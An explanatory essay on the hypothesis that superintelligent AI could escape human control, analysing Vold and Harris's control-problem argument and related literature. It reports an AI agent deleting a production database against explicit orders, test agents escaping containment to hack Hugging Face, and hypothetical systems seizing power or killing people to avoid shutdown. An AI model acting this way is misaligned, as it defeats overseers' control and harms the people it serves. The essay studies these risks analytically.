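# Superintelligence escaping human control as the central hypothesis of AI safety research

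## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, which can range from bad medical advice to human extinction. A large part of the field grew up around the most extreme harms. The superintelligence hypothesis is that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

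That sentence joins five claims:

- AI comes to exceed humans by far.
- People cannot control a system of that kind.
- Its goals differ from theirs.
- It pursues those goals by harmful means.
- Nobody can undo the harm.

The hypothesis requires all five conditions together. A system that outthinks everyone but shuts down on request would be a powerful tool. An uncontrollable system whose goals happened to match people's might even benefit them. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be among the worst events in history, but not existential. Sceptics dispute different conditions. Some, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, think AI will never acquire the abilities it would need. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

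Two philosophical assessments examine the hypothesis in more depth than most. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) restate the case for it as a numbered argument and look for the weak steps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the single decisive event the hypothesis describes with a catastrophe that builds from many smaller AI harms.

### Superintelligence and general intelligence

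The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. A system that matched a competent professional at every task wouldn't qualify either, because it wouldn't greatly exceed human performance.

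The definition concerns only performance. It leaves open how anyone would build such a system and whether the system would be conscious. Vold and Harris complain that Hollywood has misled people on this point with its conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity. The scholarly worry does not depend on the system being conscious or malicious.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, and definitions of it vary. Vold and Harris adopt a definition based on breadth, under which a system has general intelligence if it can use the same core set of cognitive resources for a wide range of tasks. Another common definition also requires skill, so that an AGI must do at least as well as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. The choice of definition matters more now than it did in 2021, when Vold and Harris could write that AI systems worked only in specific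 domains. Today's general-purpose models arguably meet the first definition, but whether they meet the second is open to dispute.

As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, pursuing goals by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and write most of the code at the companies that build them. This changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, still described agents that lost track of their progress on longer tasks. No existing system is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however, because his definition requires a great lead over people in nearly every field, and the models have a wide lead in some fields but none in others.

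An AI system may not need to surpass humans in every domain to be dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the best-known proponents of the hypothesis, has written only of a "sufficiently capable machine". Vold and Harris also consider systems well above human level in just some relevant domains. A system with superhuman skill at hacking and strategy might be hard enough to control even if it had no skill at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

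### Existential risk

Everyone agrees that a risk of human extinction is an existential risk, but most scholars include other risks too. Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny.

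Bostrom later separated existential risks from lesser catastrophes by scope (how many people are affected) and severity (how badly they are affected). To count as existential, a risk must affect all or almost all future generations, and the harm must be death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A large pandemic can harm many people severely without being an existential risk, because later generations recover.

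The broader definitions are harder to apply. Whether humanity has gone extinct is a matter of fact, but "potential" and "drastic" require judgements about what a good future contains, and reasonable people will make them differently. If a superintelligence kept eight billion people fed, healthy and permanently powerless, that would very probably be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but not under one limited to extinction. Vold and Harris found only one author who uses the narrow definition, but they concentrate on extinction anyway because it is the least controversial case.

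Vold and Harris also borrow a distinction between direct and indirect extinction. In direct extinction, the event itself kills everyone, as a gamma-ray burst striking the whole planet might. In indirect extinction, the event sets off a chain of effects that eventually kills everyone. Nuclear war is the usual example of the indirect kind. The explosions would probably leave many survivors, who might then face ruined land and a shortage of essential resources for years. Direct extinction is very hard to bring about because the event has to reach every living person. Vold and Harris judge direct extinction from AI to be even less probable than indirect extinction.

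### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Official documents share this basic definition but differ on how severe the situation must be for the term "loss of control" to apply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the term much more broadly, for risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its wording doesn't require the loss to be permanent or even long-lasting. The chapter is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for companies that build general-purpose AI.

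Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code's definition with the one in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report and found that the two give different results for cases that have already happened. In one case, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct it, so the case arguably meets the Code's definition, but it does not meet the Report's because regaining control was easy. They also noted that the 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left it unclear whether the definition covers cases where recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2026 wording does cover them.

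In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards. This was a loss of control by any reasonable reading of the EU definition, but not by the Report's definition, because people could still regain control of the agents.

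Both definitions are reasonable. A low bar suits a regulator, who wants companies to look for trouble while it is still small. But the superintelligence hypothesis concerns only the most severe loss of control, and evidence for milder kinds is at best indirect evidence for that one. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is damaging and expensive but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. They searched 130 works for scenarios specific enough to estimate their cost in dollars and found twelve, four of which ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, power failures and economic disruption.

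The Safety Report also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. The superintelligence hypothesis is about active loss, in which AI systems act in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss, people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI, without any system resisting them.

### Possible, probable, or the most important

People who argue about the hypothesis often have claims of different strength in mind.

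The weakest version of the hypothesis is that the catastrophe is possible. Supporting it requires a coherent path from present technology to the disaster, with no step that logic or physics rules out. Philosophical argument can provide such a path, and Vold and Harris set out to do this. Their reconstruction concludes with a claim about what it is possible to build. They decline to attach probabilities because an existential catastrophe has no precedent, so nobody can check an estimate of its likelihood against a record. Sorting plausible scenarios from science fiction is still worth doing, but showing that a catastrophe is possible establishes little, since an asteroid strike next year is also possible.

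The claim that the catastrophe is probable is a forecast, and it requires a different kind of evidence, about what companies are likely to build, how trained systems behave, and how much access people will give them. Experts disagree widely, and the Safety Report traces their disagreement to these same questions. Some consider the scenarios implausible, while others take extinction seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, though he called the risk from existing models low. In this debate, "probable" usually means likely enough to be alarming given the stakes, and seldom means more likely than not.

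A further claim is that this is the most important risk from AI. Supporting it requires estimates of the other risks and a rule for weighing a small chance of losing everything against a large chance of losing something. It is independent of the claim that the catastrophe is probable. A person might think the catastrophe fairly likely and still rank AI-assisted bioterrorism first, while someone who gives the catastrophe a chance of one in a thousand might rank it first because of the stakes alone. Public statements tend to blur this distinction. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other prominent people signed a sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They could sign it without ranking the risk first or believing that superintelligence would be the cause.

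### From Butler to Russell

The oldest ancestor of the hypothesis is a letter the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Butler argued that machines were evolving, with human choice in the role of natural selection, and that they would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the letter includes a footnote on the evolution of the tobacco pipe. The catastrophe he described is also mild. People become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and the machines treat them kindly because they need humans to repair them and build new ones. Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and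 he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Alan Turing took up this idea, crediting Butler, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not say what goals the machines would have.

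In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew two lessons from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The first was that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not find out that they should switch it off until it is too late, even if the switch works perfectly. The second was that a machine may achieve the goal it was given without doing what people want. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons, trained on war games because nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He compared this to the old stories in which magic grants a wish to the letter. Neither lesson depends on the machine being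 cleverer than its makers, which makes Wiener's argument in some ways stronger than those that came after it.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could come to exceed humans by far. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

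For the next few decades these ideas remained speculation. The astronomer Martin Rees likened belief in a coming "singularity" of runaway technological progress to belief in the Rapture. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, calls his scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time.

Organised work on the problem began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to create safe advanced AI. He expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. The future would then depend on whether it was what he called a Friendly AI, one whose actions are on the whole good for humanity. He proposed that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, in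 so far as their wishes agreed. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and focused on its dangers. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

Bostrom connected this line of thought to existential risk. His 2002 paper listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. He later described an AI with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments and brought them to a wide public. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the surge of research and funding that followed. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) made the case from within mainstream computer science, and traced the problem to the ordinary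 practice of building machines to pursue fixed objectives that people specify imperfectly.

Bostrom and Russell each defend the hypothesis in a book. Vold and Harris looked in both books for an explicit statement of the argument, with its premises and inferences in order, and did not find one.

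## The argument as Vold and Harris set it out

Vold and Harris wrote the argument out in full because its structure is, in their words, "rarely, if ever, explicitly laid out". The nearest attempts they found were papers by the philosophers David Chalmers (2010) and John Danaher (2015). The hypothesis is hard to judge without explicit steps, because a reader can finish a book-length defence convinced or unconvinced and still not know which claim made the difference. Once the steps are numbered, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular premise or show that a particular step doesn't follow.

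Vold and Harris wrote the chapter for skeptical academics and for use in university teaching. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Karina Vold*, Vold dates the writing to 2019 and recalls that philosophers, and academics in general, "still needed some convincing" that AI poses an existential risk at all.

### From P1 to C3

The control problem argument has four premises (P) and three conclusions (C). In close paraphrase:

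- P1. It is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over every other kind of intelligence.
- P2. If an AI has such an advantage over humans, people may be unable to control it.
- C1. So it is possible to build an AI system that people cannot control (from P1 and P2).
- P3. How intelligent an AI system is and what goals it has are logically independent.
- C2. So it is possible to build an AI that people cannot control and whose goals fail to match human values (from C1 and P3).
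- P4. It is likely that AI systems will converge on certain intermediate goals that harm human interests.
- C3. So it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence (from C2 and P4).

P1 concerns the development of a powerful AI system. Historically, such a system was expected to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Vold and Harris think this is neither inevitable nor impossible, but they add that people might make the improvements themselves. P2 connects power with control, mainly through a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. C1 is the control problem itself. It doesn't yet establish a danger, because a system that nobody can control might do no harm.

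P3 rests on the orthogonality thesis, and it means we cannot assume that anything so intelligent would also be good. This leads to C2, in which a system has the wrong goals and nobody can correct it. Wrong goals could still be harmless, for example if the system only wanted to list prime numbers and needed little to do it. P4 gives a reason to expect harm. It rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would all have reason to acquire resources, including those that people need to live.

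Vold and Harris draw a weaker conclusion than many others who have written the argument down. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine a version with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives another short version, which starts from the claim that people will build systems that pursue goals and ends with AI controlling most of the future, at odds with human welfare. Both are predictions, whereas C3 is a claim about what it is possible to build and could be true even if nobody ever built it.

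### Where the steps are weak

Vold and Harris argue that certain systems are "possible" to build, that people "may" be unable to control them, and that harmful goals are "likely". They don't define these three expressions of uncertainty, and they combine them in ways that aren't logically valid.

C1 needs the qualification "for all anyone knows". Suppose it is possible to build a safe with a door a metre thick, and that burglars may be unable to open it, since none has ever tried. It doesn't follow that it is possible to build a safe burglars cannot open, because they might have a drill that goes through any thickness of steel. It follows only that, for all anyone knows, such a safe is possible. Vold and Harris use wording closer to this in their discussion, where they say people "could risk losing control". The qualification does little harm to their argument, because a study of risk is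 about what might happen for all anyone knows. But it does mean that C1 doesn't establish what engineers can build.

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" causes a different problem. Bostrom uses it for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Vold and Harris explain in a footnote that they depart from this, and use it for capacity well above human level in some relevant domains. In their sense, P1 is easy to accept. If mathematics counts as a relevant domain, the models that have solved famous open problems may already have the advantage. But P2 is then much harder to accept, since a program can be far better than any mathematician at proving theorems and still stop when someone closes it. In Bostrom's sense, P2 is nearly trivial, because people may obviously fail to control a system able to dominate the world, and P1 is the doubtful premise. The argument looks strongest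 when the phrase has Vold and Harris's sense in P1 and Bostrom's in P2, but it is then invalid because the premises use the phrase differently.

Vold and Harris mention what the argument is missing when they discuss narrow systems. For a narrow system to set off an intelligence explosion, they say, it must also have "sufficient capacities for real-world modification". They also follow Russell in thinking that narrow systems become dangerous when they run something critical, such as stock markets or military decisions. A system is hard to control if it is superhuman at a skill that bears on control, such as hacking or persuasion, and has enough access to the world to use it. The numbered premises include neither condition.

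The step to C2 relies on logical independence, which is a very weak relation. Two properties are logically independent if they can combine in any way without contradiction. A solid gold sphere a kilometre wide is logically possible, but nobody could collect enough gold to make one. Likewise, the orthogonality thesis shows at most that a brilliant system with terrible goals is logically possible, not that any method people might really use to build AI would produce one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis about the right weight: the fact that a system is very capable "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals". That is a reason for care, but bad goals might still be common or very rare.

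Logical independence also favours neither side. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, it is just as possible, logically, for an uncontrollable system to have goals that match human values perfectly. Showing that such a system would be dangerous requires looking at how companies train AI systems and what goals result. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point, which they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety depends on the goals that future systems actually acquire. Human intentions, training material and technical limits will probably constrain those goals, so what is true of nearly all possible goals may not apply to them.

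The word "intelligence" may change meaning between P1 and P3. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that skill at finding means to an end can serve any end. But they argue that only a system with a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on and revise its goals, would threaten humanity, and that such a system might not keep a monstrous goal. If they are right, C2 does not follow, because P1 and P3 are about different kinds of intelligence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their goals in this way. The reply seems right to me, but its evidence comes from one species with one evolutionary history.

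C2 is also too easy to satisfy. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system would count as misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Misalignment that slight threatens nobody, so the argument for C3 depends almost entirely on P4.

Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the hypothesis, points out that power can be useful to an agent, whatever its goals, without the agent pursuing it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Catastrophe requires a wide range of AI systems to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. P4 is far weaker, since an AI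 that outbid hospitals for electricity would have an intermediate goal harmful to human interests, yet humanity would survive.

Showing that an AI could seize power on a huge scale isn't enough to show that humanity would go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that extinction needs its own argument. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so the argument has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

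Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, express a similar idea as a formula, p = c × g × e. The chance that a given source of risk causes extinction (p) is the chance of a catastrophe (c), times the chance that the catastrophe becomes global (g), times the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction (e). If c, g and e were each one in ten, p would be one in a thousand. P4 bears mainly on c, and Vold and Harris have no premise about g or e.

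P4 is also unnecessary for their conclusion, C3. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, one possible goal is the extinction of humanity. An uncontrollable system with that goal would pose an existential threat, so C3 would be true even without instrumental convergence. P4 matters because it gives a reason to think that many ordinary goals could also lead to catastrophe. That affects how likely a catastrophe is, but C3 is only about whether one is possible.

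### A repaired version

Most of these faults have the same cure, which is to describe one scenario from beginning to end and attach a single expression of uncertainty to the whole of it. The following version is an original reconstruction, and Vold and Harris do not propose it:

1. Someone builds and deploys an AI system that pursues goals, greatly exceeds people in the skills that bear on gaining and keeping power, and has enough access to the world to use them.
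2. Given 1, the system's goals differ from the intended ones by so much that concern for humanity would not restrain it.
3. Given 1 and 2, the system seeks power or resources on a scale that endangers humanity.
4. Given 1 to 3, people fail to notice in time or cannot stop it.
5. Given 1 to 4, everyone dies, or humanity permanently loses its potential.

To show that the catastrophe is possible, a proponent now has to show that all five things could happen together, given what people know about the technology and about each other. This is harder than showing that each could happen separately. For example, either of two candidates may win an election, but they cannot both win it. To show that the catastrophe is probable, the proponent has to estimate the chance of each thing happening, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply the five estimates. If each is 80%, the result is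 about 33%; if each is 50%, it is about 3%.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an argument of this form with six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will become feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe.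 The premise about incentives fills a gap in the control problem argument, which has no premise that anybody would build the dangerous system.

One drawback of the repair is that the orthogonality thesis no longer supports any line by itself and is useful only against people who think that intelligence guarantees good goals. Another is that most of the lines now depend on evidence about companies, training methods and safeguards, which philosophy alone cannot supply. And even if multiplying the probabilities of the lines gives a low result, that is the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others.

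### The verdict

Vold and Harris conclude that the danger is "a (very) low probability risk". In their view, it depends critically on assumptions about what might motivate an advanced AI and about its power to change the world. They add that the argument supports only an indirect existential risk. Some of their doubt comes from finding few compelling examples in the literature. They think the best-known scenarios are so strange that readers are inclined to dismiss them as science fiction, but suggest that, more charitably, these are toy examples of a broader concern that remains possible.

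This verdict is hard to reconcile with their refusal to assign probabilities. "Very low" is a judgement of probability even without a number, and nothing in the argument supports it. Premises about what is possible are compatible with a chance of one in two or one in a billion. Uncertain assumptions are grounds for calling a risk low only if there is reason to think them improbable. Vold and Harris themselves write that the motivations of a future AI are difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict. Their reasoning supports the conclusion that the probability is unknown.

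Vold and Harris don't give a number for "low". They may have used the word loosely, to warn readers not to mistake C3 for a forecast. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite estimates by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that range from 0.00003% to 5% for various scenarios that could lead to an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Many people would call both figures low, though the larger is more than 100,000 times the smaller. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, raised it to more than 10% by May 2022, and called the risk "disturbingly substantive". It is therefore unclear whether Vold and Harris disagree with him about the size of the risk or would only describe it differently.

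Part of the verdict is also dated. Vold and Harris cite Russell's view that humanity had so far been protected by the limited abilities of AI systems, most of which operated in virtual worlds or laboratories. Companies now let AI agents act on live computer systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This makes the assumption about power to change the world easier to accept. The assumption about motivations is less settled, and Vold's profile still lists the strength of the instrumental convergence thesis as a research interest.

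### Deliberate killing and consciousness

Vold and Harris call the risk only indirect because, they write, none of the scenarios they discuss has an AI directly eliminating the whole population. But one of their examples comes close. They quote Russell's story of a machine that reverses ocean acidification through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so that people slowly suffocate. Vold and Harris regard the deaths as a side effect of habitat destruction, which would make the risk indirect. However, the loss of oxygen would reach everyone, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere as an example of direct risk.

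A clearer case, described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is an AI agent that improves unexpectedly fast and wipes out humanity before anyone can interfere with its objectives. They classify this as a direct risk, and specifically an agency risk, in which some actor deliberately tries to reach everybody. Vold and Harris discuss the same case separately from the control problem, as an AI that turns malicious. They object that such decisions seem to presuppose "something akin to consciousness or strong intentionality" (intentionality is a philosopher's term for the way thoughts are about things). They think artificial consciousness is far off, so they consider the case remote, though they don't dismiss it.

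The objection conflates deliberate harm with malice. Suppose an AI system predicts that people will switch it off and that it will then fail at its task, so it selects a plan that kills them. The killing is deliberate in the sense that the system chose the plan because of it, but this explanation doesn't require the system to hate anyone or experience anything. It does require motivations, and Vold and Harris explain in a footnote that they use that word in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that people can usefully predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Chess players do this when they say that a program wants to protect its queen. If acquiring resources can be a motivation in that sense, so can getting rid of anyone who might interfere.

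Similarly, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that in most wars the parties cause harm intentionally, but only as a means to something else. Their category of agency risk even includes an actor that sets out to reach everyone and kills them by accident. Another of Russell's examples, which Thorstad quotes, shows how this might happen. A superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run medical trials.

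*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) gives further reason to doubt that consciousness matters here. VanRullen separates phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences, from access consciousness, in which information guides reasoning and action. Planning to kill people would take something like access consciousness, but VanRullen thinks that most recent AI systems trivially have that. Phenomenal consciousness adds nothing to a system's abilities. If a magic wand gave an existing AI experiences without changing its intelligence, the AI would be no more dangerous than before, and might be safer if it came to feel empathy.

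VanRullen leaves open a possibility that could help Vold and Harris. The computations that produce consciousness might be necessary for very advanced intelligence, in which case only a conscious AI would be capable enough to destroy humanity. But the same would be true of an AI that destroyed humanity as a side effect of something else, so this would be no reason to treat deliberate killing as a special case.

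If an AI could kill deliberately for instrumental reasons, the control problem argument supports the possibility of a direct risk as well as an indirect one. Vold and Harris are right that direct extinction is hard to cause. A pandemic, for instance, would have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. But these obstacles protect people least against an agent that is looking for survivors, because it can anticipate their plans and respond. Whether an AI could ever be that capable is a separate question that has little to do with consciousness.

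### Races and weapons

Vold and Harris examine two other routes to existential catastrophe, AI races and the weaponization of AI. They call these equally important but give them less space because they resemble risks from other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The control problem did not exist before people began building intelligent systems. Giving the new problem more space is a sensible way to divide up philosophical work, but a risk's novelty does not indicate how dangerous it is.

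Races may lead developers to neglect safety. Following Bostrom, Vold and Harris consider a safety measure that developers can add only when a system is nearly finished. A careful team would have to pause to add it while its rivals caught up. Other measures might make the system slower or less capable. A team with a long lead can take such measures and stay ahead, but a team in a close race may lose by taking them. Vold and Harris conclude that neglecting safety poses an existential risk only indirectly, by making a loss of control more likely.

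A race could also lead to war. A government that expects a rival to gain technological dominance through AI has a motive to attack first, and talk of a race encourages governments to see each other as enemies. Such a war need not involve AI systems. Vold and Harris leave open whether it would be severe enough to count as existential.

Vold and Harris are also concerned about nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Missile submarines provide that ability as long as the enemy cannot find them. AI might make them findable by analysing surveillance data and guiding underwater drones, and a first strike could then disarm the other side. In a crisis, even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early. A mistaken belief that the enemy has such AI could be enough to create this pressure.

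Vold and Harris call the result an indirect catastrophic risk, and "perhaps even existential". Their caution is consistent with *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, which finds a strong case for preventing nuclear war but judges it unclear how plausible such a war is as a cause of extinction. Still, AI could lead to catastrophe this way with much less capability than the control problem requires. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, likewise describe causal pathways from AI to existential risk that do not assume hypothetical future capabilities.

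Vold and Harris include both people who misuse AI and weapons that select their own targets under weaponization. A malicious person might use AI to invent an airborne virus or launch a country's nuclear arsenal. Vold and Harris consider this threat serious but theoretically straightforward, and they classify it as indirect because AI would be just one link in the causal chain, perhaps a distant one.

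Lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention, could make wars easier to start and therefore more likely. Extinction would still require a long chain of further events, including political disruption and widespread mass murder. Vold and Harris judge the risk extremely important but similar in kind to the risk from nuclear weapons.

They also discuss a scenario from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in which armed drones somehow learn to operate independently of their controllers and then destroy humanity. Vold and Harris classify the scenario by how the drones become independent. It is a case of misuse if someone has hacked them, but it is the control problem again if they have malfunctioned, begun to improve themselves and developed goals harmful to people.

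## Whether AI would come to exceed humans by far

The control problem argument starts from the premise that people could build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so it needs an explanation of how a machine would get so far ahead. The traditional explanation is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one.

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone and doesn't explain how people would build it. It assumes that each machine would build its successor. It also doesn't address the possibility that the improvements get smaller each time, in which case even an endless series of them might add up to very little.

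### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
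2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. The timing is deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

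Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. One is that the brain is a kind of machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. Since his definition requires only the intelligence of an average person, today's models arguably reached it in about half that time.

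Premise 2 depends on whether the method people use to build the first AI is easy to improve. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would be only as clever as the brain it copied. Machine learning is easier to improve because developers can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer, and all of today's leading models come from machine learning.

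Premise 3 is a more exact form of Good's argument. If people build a system that is 10% more intelligent than they are, and every system can build another that exceeds it by the same percentage, intelligence grows like compound interest and eventually passes any given level. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by at least the same proportion. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations.

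Critics often object that intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require it to be. It requires an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to improve that same ability, and a link between it and other abilities that matter, such as science or warfare. That link could be weak. A machine might become far better than humans at programming but remain mediocre at persuading people, which would make the intelligence explosion much less dangerous.

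### What could stop it

The first of two objections that Vold and Harris consider is that an AI might not be inclined to improve itself. They reply, drawing on Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so almost any advanced system would have a reason to seek it. This reply draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the control problem argument relies on again later, so anyone who doubts the thesis can object to the argument at both points.

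AI systems don't need their own motive to improve AI, because companies now direct them to work on AI research. Vold and Harris set aside, in a footnote, any AI that people deliberately design to improve itself, because such a system obviously would do so. An AI's own reluctance could still matter later. Chalmers suggests that a very intelligent system might realise that creating a successor is not in its interests. It would have the same difficulty making its successor share its goals that people have with AI.

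People might also prevent an intelligence explosion. Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to produce one first. He still thinks that disinclination and prevention are the most likely obstacles.

A lack of resources stops most feedback loops in nature. A growing population of bacteria runs out of food, and a series of improving AI systems might run out of energy or money. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and those systems could also find new supplies.

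Vold and Harris's second objection is that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable even if an AI has the goal of improving itself. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who speculated that exponentially growing complexity might put a "wall-of-complexity" in front of every form of intelligence. He thought this might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not smarter than us. Vold and Harris reply that the argument needs only some chance that such obstacles are absent. They conclude that an explosion is possible but not inevitable.

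This is enough to argue about what is possible, but not about how likely it is. Bengio's speculation also doesn't indicate where the limit is. A limit just above human ability would rule out superintelligence, but one a thousand times higher would give people no protection. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit.

The remaining obstacle is diminishing returns. Vold and Harris treat it as a reason an AI might be disinclined to continue, since further improvement might take more effort than it is worth. But diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion even if every system in the series were determined to continue, and Chalmers considers them perhaps the most serious obstacle of their type.

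### Why returns matter

Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last. After fifty such improvements, AI would be about 117 times as capable as it was at the start. If each gain were instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), every generation would still be better than the last, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If each generation's gain is 95% of the last, ability levels off at about 7 times its starting value. If it is 98%, ability levels off at about 130 times. A researcher watching the first few generations could hardly tell these cases apart, even though the second might end in superintelligence and the first probably wouldn't.

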